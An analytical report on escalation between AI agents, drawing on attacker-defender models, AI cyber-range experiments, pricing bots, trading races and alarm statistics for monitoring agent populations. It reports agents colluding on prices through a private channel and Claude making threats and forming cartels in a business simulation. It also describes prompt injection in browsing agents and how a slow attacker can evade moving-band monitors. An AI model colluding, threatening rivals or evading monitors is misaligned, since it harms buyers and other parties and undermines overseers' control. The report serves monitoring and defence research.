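Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's investment does two things: it makes attacks stronger, and it makes existing defences less effective. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. His arms-race ratio, R, compares the value of a little more investment on each side:

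R = (rise in the chance of a breach from a bit more attack) / (fall in that chance from a bit more defence)

If R is 2, an extra unit of attack does twice as much to raise the risk as an extra unit of defence does to lower it. Let u be the attacker's investment and v the defender's. The strength of attacks is h, which starts at 1 and rises with u. The effectiveness of each unit of defence is δ, which falls as u rises, and s measures how much information the defender has about attacks. Bono's formula is then

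R = h′(1 + δvs)/(hδs) + |δ′|v/δ

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as u increases. The first term is the benefit to the attacker of stronger attacks. The second, which Bono calls the erosion premium, is the benefit of weakening defences that are already in place. It is zero if the defender has invested nothing, because there is nothing to weaken.

For example, take h = √(1 + u), δ = 1/(1 + u) and s = 1. If the attacker invests 3, attacks become twice as strong and each unit of defence has a quarter of its original effect. If the defender has invested nothing, R is 0.5. If it has invested 4, each term equals 1 and R is 2, so the defender's investment has shifted the balance at the margin towards the attacker. That investment still reduced the chance of a breach. If the chance was 20% before either side invested, it would be 33% with the attacker's investment alone and 20%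 again with both.

R and the growth factor both have a threshold at 1, but R compares how effective the two sides' investments are, while the growth factor depends on how strongly each side responds. A race with a high R can still settle. Bono proves that the basic version of his model settles from any starting point if there is only one resting point and each side moves gradually towards its best response. This result depends on limiting how quickly attackers can erode defences. Bono notes that there may be several resting points if defences lose their effectiveness exponentially. The two sides can also overshoot if they adjust in large steps.

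In Bono's model, the attacker's best response to more defence can change direction. At first, more defence gives the attacker more to gain by eroding it, so the attacker invests more. Past a certain point, the defence is so strong that further attack is no longer worthwhile, and the attacker invests less. A tester who measured the attacker's reaction at only one level of defence could easily get its sign wrong at another level.

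Bono's main result concerns defenders with many attack surfaces, or ways in, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops. When a fixed capacity for analysing threats has to cover N surfaces, the starting value of R is multiplied by

N/(1 + γ(N − 1))

where γ is the extent to which information about attacks on one surface helps to protect the others. If R is 0.5 with one surface, it rises to 5 with ten surfaces and no sharing. With γ at 0.5 it is about 0.9, and with full sharing it stays at 0.5. All of this is theory. Bono fitted no data, and the values in these examples are invented.

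### A line between containment and runaway

The other model comes from two economists in the US Federal Reserve System. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a race between an attacker's capability, C, and a defender's stock of prevention, P. Prevention here means removing opportunities for attack, for instance by withdrawing a password or deleting a dangerous tool. Their equations are

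dC/dt = C(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξC

The attacker's capability grows at rate μ without prevention, and more slowly as prevention P rises. It decays at rate δ, which is unrelated to Bono's δ. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate π (a variable here, not the mathematical constant), and the attacker finds new opportunities at rate ξ per unit of capability.

With the values that Nagaraj and Lee use (μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5), the two sides balance when C is 0.6 and P is about 1.6. But this balance is unstable. A line through it divides all possible starting points into two groups. In one group, the attacker's capability eventually collapses, and in the other, prevention runs out and capability grows without limit.

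For a defender that starts with P = 1, the line between decline and continued growth is at an attacker capability of about 0.39. An attacker that starts at 0.35 climbs to about 0.44 before declining. One that starts at 0.45 keeps growing, even though prevention at first rises to about 1.16. As in Richardson's model, the two races look the same early on, because in both the attacker is getting stronger and the defender is adding protection.

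Nagaraj and Lee place their model in Richardson's family, but in a Richardson runaway both sides climb together, while in theirs one side climbs and the other collapses. Their defender never responds to the attacker, because π is constant. Near the balance point, each side's growth falls when the other is stronger, so both reaction coefficients are negative (−0.06 and −0.5) and their product, kl, is 0.03. Neither side has any fatigue there, so the product of the fatigue coefficients, ab, is zero. Because kl exceeds ab, the balance is unstable. A monitor that raises an alarm only when both sides are escalating would miss the most dangerous stage.

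This model is also purely theoretical. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and identify the growth rate of attackers' capability as the main unknown. In a separate calculation, they let the attacker choose how much to invest and find that more prevention always reduces that investment, whereas in Bono's model it may at first increase it. The two models concern somewhat different kinds of defence, but an experiment could test both by giving an attacking agent a fixed budget of effort and varying the protection it faces.

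### What experiments have measured

Experiments have shown that AI defenders can stop AI attackers, but this does not show that the two sides drive each other to improve. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on practice networks with and without an AI defender. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the share of targets the attacker captured from 100% to zero. On a simulated company network, the attacker moved three times more slowly and took over 45% fewer machines.

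A smaller model defended that company network less well. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did, but it failed to change stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Reaction speed is therefore a poor measure of how effective a defender's reactions are.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attack and defence will stay in balance as models improve, because both sides can use the same models. Their experiment compares attacks with and without a defender, so it does not test this claim. A lower success rate with a defender present could mean either that the attacker gave up or that it tried harder and failed.

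In an earlier experiment, described in *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes in which each team had one agent attacking the other team's machine and one defending its own. Defenders fixed at least one weakness in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3%. But only 23.9% of defenders fixed a weakness and kept their services running throughout, and only 15.2% also kept the attacker out.

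Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' success rate and either of the two stricter measures of defence. With 46 teams, the gap between the attackers' 28.3% and the defenders' 23.9% on one of those measures has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a substantial advantage for either side is still possible. The matches penalised defenders for disrupting their own services, which is a natural source of fatigue. An analyst might also be able to tell from the logs whether defenders fixed more weaknesses after an intrusion. Both teams in a match had identical machines, so the analyst could compare the team that suffered an intrusion with the one that did not, though the teams' agents may have differed in other ways by then.

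If attackers and defenders improve at the same pace, the share of attacks that succeed stays constant, so success rates alone can fail to reveal a race. Testing every version of the attacker against every version of the defender would show the improvement, as in this invented example.

| Share of attacks that succeed | First defender | Second defender | Third defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 50% | 30% | 10% |
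| Second attacker | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Third attacker | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Each attacker wins half the time against the defender of its own generation, but the third attacker beats the first defender 90% of the time, so the same-generation win rate hides the attackers' improvement. *ACEA* (2026), a test arena in which AI attackers and defenders meet over many rounds, addresses a similar problem within a single contest. It scores how potent each attack would have been if the defender had not blocked it, so it can show that an attacker is improving even while losing every round. It also reports separately how often the defence itself stopped an attack, because the target model sometimes refuses without the defence's help.

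Improvement on both sides could still have a common cause, such as better underlying models. Anthropic's system card contains an example of one side reacting to the other. In tests of agents that use a web browser, attackers hid malicious instructions in what the agent read, and 29.7% of their attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards. The safeguards then in use cut this to 6.5%. In response, Anthropic built new ones, and none of the attempts succeeded. To complete the action–reaction process, attackers would have to redesign their attacks against the new safeguards, and the zero success rate doesn't measure how well those redesigned attacks would do.

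*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) has the clearest design for a slow race, in which models learn between encounters. It trains one language model to attack another for 12 rounds, retraining the defender every round in one condition and leaving it unchanged in another. After every training step, it tests the attacks against the original, untrained defender as a fixed standard. The paper studies how varied the attacks remain, but comparing the two conditions could also show whether an adapting defender makes the attacker stronger.

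To establish a race, testers would also need a condition in which the attacker stays fixed and the defender keeps training. If each side improves more against an adapting opponent than against a fixed one, each is driving the other's improvement. If only the attacker does, it is reacting to the defender, but the defender's progress comes from its own training.

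## Applying the tests to pricing, trading and scarce resources

Markets record a price and a time for every move, so reactions are easier to measure there than in a crisis game or on a shared server. One of the clearest cases of runaway escalation between two programs occurred on an Amazon page in April 2011, and readers can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

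*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the seller profnath offered a new one for $1,730,045.91. Another seller, bordeebook, wanted $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

Both sellers were evidently using pricing programs. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. The table applies this factor to bordeebook's first price.

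| Cycles since the first sighting | Predicted price | Price Eisen saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,788,233 | Nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

The prediction is only $41 too high after ten cycles. The prices doubled about every three days. If they had started at around $135, they would have taken 51 cycles, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak.

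In Richardson's model, a and b were both 1 because neither program's new price depended on its own last price. The reaction coefficients k and l were 1.27 and 0.998, and there was no grievance term. Prices kept escalating because kl, at 1.268, was greater than ab, at 1. Raising the price of a book that nobody is buying costs nothing, so nothing limited the increases.

The end of the climb confirms that bordeebook was reacting. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's price.

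Neither seller seems to have wanted this. Eisen thought that profnath was trying to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. He guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have bought profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a higher price. Profnath's program was therefore always undercutting, even as prices rose. A reviewer who checked only profnath's rule would have seen nothing that could push prices up. The race would have settled only if bordeebook's markup had been below 0.17% or profnath's discount above 21%.

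If both programs had undercut by 0.17%, prices would have fallen instead, halving about every 200 days. Competing sellers usually escalate by cutting prices, so testers studying a price war should count cuts, not increases, as the hostile moves.

### The race for speed

Trading firms compete to react to news first. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises a study by the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim of two securities that track the same American share index, a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a minute but not over a millisecond, so when one price moves, a fast program can trade the other security before its price catches up. Between 2005 and 2011, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but they stayed just as profitable.

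Firms spent heavily for a share of that profit. In 2010, a new $300 million cable cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and some firms reportedly paid $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave links made it look obsolete. If every firm becomes 3 milliseconds faster, each wins about as often as before but now pays for the cable. Each firm reacts to the gap between its speed and its rivals', and each wants to be ahead. In the version of Richardson's model that fits this behavior, the race can escalate without limit.

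The shrinking opportunities, however, are weak evidence that the firms were reacting to one another. Their duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 in six years, halving about every 19 months. Computers double in speed about every 18 months, by a common rule of thumb, so better hardware could have made all the firms faster even if none had been watching the others. The cable is better evidence, since saving 3 milliseconds is worth that much only to a firm whose rivals are nearly as fast. A researcher could also check whether firms that lost business to the cable's first users bought access sooner than other firms.

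Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often firms race for the same trade. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who tried to trade and lost. The researchers obtained all of the messages, about 2.2 billion including rejected ones, between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

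A typical large British share had 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order. Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in the 100 largest companies, and six firms won 82% of the races.

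The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races across the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year in total. Firms that post offers charge everyone more to cover the risk of losing these races. According to the study, a market design that removed the races, such as batch auctions, would cut this cost of trading by 17%.

These results depend partly on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. With the longest window, 3 milliseconds, races made up 44% of volume instead of 22%. Across different windows, the worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

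Firms in a race lasting a few microseconds are mostly responding to the same event, such as a price change in Chicago, and not to each other. The arms race is the slower process in which firms buy cables and hardware because their rivals have. Counting the short races shows how large the prize is, which helps explain why firms keep investing, but it does not give a reaction coefficient.

The method is still useful for AI agents. When agents compete for files or computing time, most of their attempts fail, so a log of only successful actions would omit most of the competition.

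### How much trading triggers more trading

Some researchers have tried to measure reaction across a whole market with a branching ratio, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a Hawkes process to 24 million price changes in S&P 500 futures, using windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The ratio rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007. At those ratios, a price change caused by outside news led to an average of about 1.4 changes in total, including itself, in the late 1990s and about 4 after 2007. Filimonov and Sornette linked the rise to the spread of automated trading.

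To check whether busier markets alone had raised the ratio, the researchers kept the number of price changes each day the same but randomized their timing within the day. The ratio estimated from the randomized data was well below the one estimated from the real data.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same futures and found no rise. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the influence of a price change fades quickly. Hardiman and colleagues allowed it to fade slowly and fitted two months of data at a time. The ratio they estimated stayed close to 1, the threshold for a runaway, from 1998 to 2011.

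Hardiman and colleagues also showed how the earlier trend could have arisen. They simulated markets whose ratio was always 1 but whose fastest reactions became quicker over the years, then analysed them with the earlier method. The method produced a ratio below 1 that rose steadily. Slow reactions often fall outside its 30-minute window, so the window captures more reactions as traders speed up. Hardiman and colleagues agree that short-term reaction increased, but not that total reaction did.

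Anyone monitoring AI agents could make the same mistake. If a new model responds to its rivals in seconds where the old one took an hour, a ratio measured over ten minutes will rise even if the new model is no more likely to respond. Testers should set the measurement window in proportion to the agents' response time.

*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) replied that the ratio near 1 was itself an artefact. A few unusually long gaps between events can raise the estimate, as can changes in the rate of outside events. Fitting the model to data that mixed periods of purely random events at different rates gave a ratio close to 1, although the true ratio was 0.

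For example, suppose events arrive at random, ten a minute in a busy hour and one a minute in a quiet hour, and none triggers another. The average rate is 5.5 a minute, but ten out of every eleven events fall in the busy hour, so the average rate just after an event is about 9.2. A model that assumes a constant background rate would attribute the higher rate to events triggering one another rather than to their common cause, the busy hour.

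Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, accepts the criticism that the original estimates were biased, but Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that the ratio depends little on the length of the window. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) reports that the estimate still trades off against the assumed background rate, even when that rate can change every half hour. It also reports that researchers cannot use standard statistical criteria to choose between the versions.

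A record may also contain a short runaway even when its estimated ratio is just below 1. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) simulated a calm process with a ratio of 0.65, interrupted by a brief episode at 1.35. The true ratio averaged 0.79 over time, but fitting a single ratio to the whole record typically gave 0.96. The paper also notes that analysts often calculate the ratio as the share of events triggered by other events, which can never reveal a runaway because a share cannot exceed 1.

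Even a perfect estimate of the ratio would not measure an arms race. When a firm splits a large order into many small ones, its own trades follow one another and raise the ratio, even if the firm isn't reacting to a rival. A price rise followed by a fall also counts as one event triggering another, though nothing has escalated. To measure how traders react to each other, researchers would need to know who made each trade and whether it was a buy or a sell.

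### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 a large order to sell S&P 500 futures set off a burst of automated trading. The futures price plunged, and the fall spread to other markets, parts of which dropped by up to 60%. Filimonov and Sornette estimate that the branching ratio rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak. At 0.72, each outside event leads to about 3.6 price changes in total, and at 0.95 it leads to about 20.

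When a ratings agency downgraded Greece's debt on 27 April, by comparison, prices fell by a similar amount and trading volume was almost as high, but the ratio hardly changed. The ratio therefore distinguished a fall caused by outside news from one that the market's own activity had amplified.

The ratio may even have risen early enough to serve as a warning. At 2.30 p.m. on 6 May, 15 minutes before the peak, the rate of trading looked much as it had on 27 April, but the ratio was already above the level it exceeds only 5% of the time. An alarm set at that level would be too sensitive, though. The researchers updated the ratio every five minutes, about 81 times a day, so ordinary readings would trigger about four false alarms daily. The evidence also covers only two days, both chosen because prices fell sharply, so it cannot show how often the ratio rises without a crash.

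The peak of 0.95 is harder to interpret than the early rise. Later work by the same researchers shows that a sudden change in the pace of trading can inflate the estimate, and the pace changed suddenly during the crash, reaching 194 price changes in one second. The true value may also have exceeded 1 for a few minutes and been averaged out by the fit.

A high ratio can be normal. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimated ratios for 2,787 electricity contracts and found them close to 1 in both normal and stressed conditions. Stress raised them by an average of only 0.0025. An alarm set at 0.9 would presumably have sounded all the time in that market. A monitor therefore has to compare the ratio with the normal level for the system it watches.

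### When trading agents share a model

If many traders rely on the same language model, they may move together whether or not they watch one another. Nagaraj and Lee, whose work also includes an attacker–defender model, treat both cases mathematically. In one case, a single fault in the shared model affects every agent that uses it. Unlike adding unrelated traders, adding more of these agents does not dilute the risk, however many there are.

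In the second case, each agent's action also depends on what the others do, which multiplies any initial push. Suppose bad news alone would make each agent sell 10 shares, and each also sells extra shares equal to half the average agent's total sales. Each ends up selling 20. If they copy more under stress, so that the extra rises to 80% of the average, each sells 50, even though the news and the model are the same.

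This part of their work is also purely theoretical, but an experiment could separate the two cases by giving trading agents the same news and hiding other agents' trades from half of them. The isolated agents' sales would come from the news and the shared model, and the difference between the groups would come from agents reacting to each other's trades.

### The job queue

In Anthropic's experiment, the agents that flooded a job queue with requests faced the same kind of incentive as the trading firms. The system accepted only 117 of the 2.4 million requests in one run, so one agent's gain was largely another's loss.

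Suppose the system picks requests at random and ten agents send them at the same rate. Each agent gets about 12 of the 117 jobs. If one agent doubles its rate and the others do not, it gets about 21. Once all ten have doubled their rates, each is back to about 12, and the system has twice as many requests to handle. This incentive could start a race, but it is not evidence that a race took place.

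Anthropic presents the run as an example of conformity between copies of a model, which would mean the flood had a common cause. The published rate of 30 requests per second fits this interpretation somewhat better than a race, in which agents would probably have started slowly and sped up at different times. However, this evidence is weak because it is a single rate without timings.

The total number of requests could help show whether polling escalated. One program polling at the full rate of 30 requests a second would take about 22 hours to make 2.4 million requests. If 22 programs made them in one hour, they must have polled at about the full rate from the start, so they could not have escalated. If the same 22 programs ran for ten hours, most must have started late or slowly. Anthropic did not report the number of programs or the length of the run, but its logs should contain both.

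The agents had no other way to coordinate, and Anthropic suggests giving them a forum to agree on rules for sharing. This might work whether the agents were reacting to each other or acting out of habit, so its success would not show which was the cause.

### More capable agents and scarce resources

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that decided each round whether to request a shared resource that could serve only some of them. If it could serve every agent that asked, those agents each scored a point and the others each lost one. If too many asked, those that asked each lost a point and the others each scored one.

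The agents ran on small, old language models with at most 410 million parameters. Each received the number of requests in recent rounds as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next number. Software then converted the prediction into a probability of making a request. "Followers" tended to make a request when the model predicted spare room, and "anti-followers" when it predicted a crowd. In the more sophisticated populations, agents used different models, adjusted how closely they followed the predictions, and in one version also formed groups with similar agents.

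The sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about half of the agents, but when it could serve fewer, they overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. Johnson attributes this to group size. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three that asks at the same time fits within a capacity of four but overloads a capacity of two.

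However, the comparison favours the simplest population. Its agents request the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so their average demand matches the capacity from the start. With room for one agent out of seven, this rule leads to overload in about 26% of rounds, compared with 91.5% for the group-forming agents. Part of that difference comes from a well-chosen rule, not from the lack of intelligence that the title suggests.

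Johnson also stresses that some individual agents did very well despite this failure. Followers won 84% of rounds at that capacity. But every agent that held back won whenever the resource was overloaded. The followers' success required little skill, since an agent that never requested the resource would have won about 90% of the time.

The overloads were not an arms race, because an agent could only ask or hold back and had no stronger move. Followers even had a negative reaction, since they asked less when they expected more demand. The set-up would still allow a replay test with unusually few runs, because a tester could change the last digit in the string and read the new probability directly from the model's output instead of running the agent hundreds of times.

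Larger models may not do better. Johnson cites a follow-up by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and performed worse than the small models.

### Threats in a simulated business

According to Anderson, Anthropic traced Claude's cartels and threats in Vending Bench Arena to business-specific training and to training meant to make it resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

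This is good evidence that training was responsible, but training can make an agent aggressive in two ways. It can raise the grievance term, so that the agent threatens rivals whatever they do, or the reaction coefficient, so that it threatens them only after they compete hard. Removing the training would end the threats in either case, so to tell the two apart, testers could run the earlier model against scripted rivals, some that never change their prices and some that repeatedly undercut it. They would also need to remove one kind of training at a time to learn which of the two kinds mattered.

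### When agents stop competing

Two businesses may be reacting strongly to each other whether they are exchanging threats or fixing prices together. Anthropic's pricing game shows how quickly agents can move from competing to colluding. The sellers all paid the same wholesale price of 10. In the first round, one told the others over a private channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which parts of the market each would serve. The seller was proposing to avoid an arms race over price at the buyers' expense.

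In a turf war over a server, a truce like this would be welcome. In a market, testers also need to measure the harm to buyers, most simply by comparing the price with two benchmarks:

collusion index = (actual price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 when sellers charge the competitive price and 1 when they charge what a monopolist would. If the competitive price is 10 and the monopoly price is 20, a price of 18 gives an index of 0.8.

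The reaction coefficient cannot replace this index, because fast, strong reactions can hold a cartel together. Suppose four sellers buy at 10, sell at 20 and share 100 sales per round equally, so each earns 250. If one cuts its price to 19 and the others take a round to respond, it makes all 100 sales and earns 900, a gain of 650. Once the others match the cut, each seller earns 225 per round, so the first seller to cut takes 26 rounds to lose what it gained. If the others match instantly, it gains nothing and has no reason to cut.

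A seller that matches a rival's price exactly has a reaction of 1, the boundary between prices settling and running away. Nothing pulls prices back to a particular level, so they stay wherever the sellers set them, which can be at cost or far above it.

In the version of Anthropic's game without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny. The theory of perfect competition also predicts identical prices, since every seller should end up charging 10. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but does not say how far above 10 the prices were. Copies of one model that pay the same wholesale price might also add the same markup without looking at the listings.

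The table shows how testers could tell these possibilities apart by looking at the price and then having a scripted seller undercut the others for one round.

| Situation | Price before the cut | Likely response to the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Price war | Falling towards cost | Further cuts |
| Settled competition | Close to cost | Almost none, since there is no room to go lower |
| Collusion | Well above cost | Matching or punishment, then a return to the high price |
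| Shared habit | Possibly well above cost | None |

Hiding the public listings would be another check. If the prices came from a shared habit, they would stay identical, but if they depended on what the sellers could see, they would drift apart. The test could also give each seller a different wholesale price. Copies that apply the same markup would then charge different prices, while sellers that match one another would still charge the same.

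## Raising an alarm and damping the escalation

Tests on saved logs can take weeks, but people running agents on a live system have to notice runaway escalation while they can still stop it. They need an estimate of the growth factor that updates as quickly as the agents act, and a rule for when to raise the alarm.

### A rolling growth factor

Three readings of an agent's level, taken now, five rounds ago and ten rounds ago, give a rough estimate of the growth factor. The estimate is the fifth root of the ratio of the latest five-round increase to the one before it. In the earlier runaway example, where two agents have fatigue of 0.5 and reactions of 0.6, each agent's level rises from 0 to 6.1 after five rounds and 15.9 after ten. The second increase is 1.61 times the first, so the growth factor is 1.1.

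Noise makes this much less reliable. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the estimate after ten rounds could easily be between 0.97 and 1.28. After ten more rounds it would be between about 1.05 and 1.16, which is enough to confirm a runaway, but each agent's level would have risen from 16 to 57 by then.

Some evidence suggests that early readings can be informative. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated societies of agents for 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions but different models. The outcomes ranged from stable government to total collapse, and the societies had visibly diverged within the first week. Each society was run only once, so we can't tell how often the same early signs would lead to the same outcome.

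Economists face a similar problem when detecting bubbles in asset prices. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022) reviews tests for explosive growth in a series (a growth factor above 1) and methods for dating when it began. Explosive growth in an asset's price suggests a bubble only if its dividends are not also growing explosively. Likewise, if two agents send requests to a server at an accelerating rate, the operator should check whether their workload is accelerating before concluding that they are racing.

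A standard alarm rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations that would each look harmless alone. After every round it updates a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Here z is how far the latest level lies above its forecast, in standard deviations. The forecast could come from a Richardson equation fitted while the agents were calm. If the alarm goes off when S passes 5, and the deviations are independent and normally distributed, a calm pair of agents sets off a false alarm about once every 940 rounds. If their levels start to run one standard deviation above the forecast, the alarm goes off after about ten rounds.

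*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when an agent is failing at its task. Having a second language model judge every step would be expensive, so the system uses one only as a further check. Similarly, an operator watching for arms races could use replay tests to check the pairs that a cheap alarm has flagged.

### When normal behaviour keeps changing

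An alarm needs a baseline of normal behaviour, but the behaviour of agents that learn changes over time. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) introduced tests of whether an agent or group has changed between two points in time. The tests need only the agents' answers, so an operator can use them on another company's agents. But they don't distinguish changes caused by an arms race from those caused by ordinary learning.

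*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) extended this approach to continuous monitoring. Five agents asked each other questions, including some whose correct answers changed over time. The researchers summarised the group's behaviour as one number per round and raised an alarm when that number left a band around its past average. Ordinary learning set off repeated alarms when they fixed the band early on, but recalculating it from the latest 200 rounds largely stopped those alarms.

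The moving band could miss gradual changes. Helm and colleagues made one agent give a planted answer increasingly often, eventually 75% of the time. The alarm caught the change when the increase took 10 rounds but mostly missed it when the increase took 800, and the slow version left the other agents less accurate in the long run. They also proved that a sufficiently slow attacker can evade any moving band of this kind, up to some limit on the damage.

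A slow arms race could also escape the alarm. Once a level has climbed in a straight line for longer than the window, the newest reading is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the window's average, however steep the line, because the climb also increases the standard deviation. An alarm set at 2 or 3 standard deviations will therefore not respond to the climb itself. A steep climb would probably set it off at the start, while most of the window was still flat, but noise could hide a gradual one.

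The best protection is probably a moving band combined with a fixed ceiling on harm, such as 20 disabled accounts a day, because the ceiling doesn't rise as fighting between the agents becomes routine.

### Forty-six false alarms a day

Twenty agents make 190 pairs. If an operator tests every pair once an hour, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the tests will produce about 46 false alarms a day (190 × 24 × 0.01). Checking them at ten minutes each would take a reviewer almost eight hours. Even if one real arms race began every day and the test always caught it, 98% of the alarms would be false.

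The simplest remedy is to run one hourly test on the whole group and test pairs only after that test raises an alarm. At the same 1% error rate, the group test gives a false alarm about every four days. However, escalation between two agents may barely change the total for all 20.

The operator could also require stronger evidence from each pair. Limiting false alarms to one a week across 190 pairs would require an error rate of about 1 in 32,000 per test. Each test would then need about 2.3 times as much data to keep an 80% chance of catching a given escalation. CUSUM with the settings above would give about five false alarms a day if each round lasted an hour.

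Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this conflicts with how alarms normally work, because nearly all practical alarms eventually go off even when nothing is wrong. If no pair of agents is racing and the operator acts on the first alarm, the false discovery rate is 100%, however long that alarm took to go off.

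One proposal is to divide the accepted error rate by the expected length of monitoring. An operator who plans to monitor for a week (168 hours) and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.1/168, or about 0.0006 per hour. This also guarantees that, if no races occur, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,680 hours, or 70 days.

To meet the limit, Dandapanthula and Ramdas give each stream of data a running score called an e-detector. Until something changes, the score's expected value never exceeds the expected number of rounds watched, so a very high score is strong evidence of a change. *E-detectors* (2022), which introduced the method, showed that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't require independent observations. This matters for agents because their moves depend on their earlier ones.

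When several pairs have high scores at once, each needs a lower score to raise an alarm. With ten such pairs, each needs only a tenth of the score that one pair would need alone. This is useful when one aggressive agent draws many others into a fight. The method also allows for dependence between streams, provided each score stays valid when the operator can see all the streams. Pairs of agents are bound to be dependent because each of the 20 agents belongs to 19 pairs.

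Agents also join and leave, and *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) offers a way to control false discoveries when data streams do the same. But *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that some strict methods keep raising the alarm threshold over time, so they can be very slow to detect a change that happens late.

### Who watches, and who can stop it

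If the agents belong to several companies, no single company can see the whole race. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, therefore advises companies that share an environment to pool their data and monitor the whole population of agents. It also advises setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer. When alarms exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

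Reid and colleagues also suggest checking the reviewers by planting known failures among the cases they see. For arms races, an operator could insert recordings of past fights and count how many the reviewers catch on a busy day. Reid and colleagues also warn against using a monitor's scores to train the agents, since this could teach the agents to evade the monitor. These recommendations are sensible but come from a review of research and industry practice, not a trial.

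On the open internet, there may be nobody to act on an alarm. Reid and colleagues note that there is no mechanism for halting agents across platforms, and that an operator who triggered such a halt might lack legal protection for the disruption it caused.

### Which term to change

A remedy can act on any part of Richardson's model. The table applies one remedy of each kind to the runaway example, in which both agents have fatigue of 0.5, reactions of 0.6 and grievances of 1. The last row instead uses the earlier case of three agents with reactions of 0.3.

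| What changes | Example | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Tell one agent to respond more mildly, cutting 0.6 to 0.2 | Settles at 8.5 and 5.4 | The milder agent ends up behind |
| Fatigue | Charge for each action, raising both from 0.5 to 0.7 | Settles at 10 each | Useful actions cost more too |
| Grievance | Make the agents' orders conflict less, cutting both from 1 to 0.1 | Still runs away, but reaches 70 after 43 time units instead of 21 | Owners may have to give something up |
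| Delay | Report the rival's level 5 time units late | Still runs away, but doubles every 26 time units instead of 7 | Slower response to a real attack |
| Number | Separate one of the three agents from the other two | The remaining pair settles at 5 | Less cooperation |

Changing one agent can be enough, because stability depends on whether the product of the two reactions is below the product of the fatigue coefficients, which is 0.25. Cutting one reaction from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the product of the reactions from 0.36 to 0.24, just enough to stop the runaway. The agents then settle at 110 and 90, but they take about 69 time units to cover half of the remaining distance to those levels. An operator should therefore aim well below the boundary.

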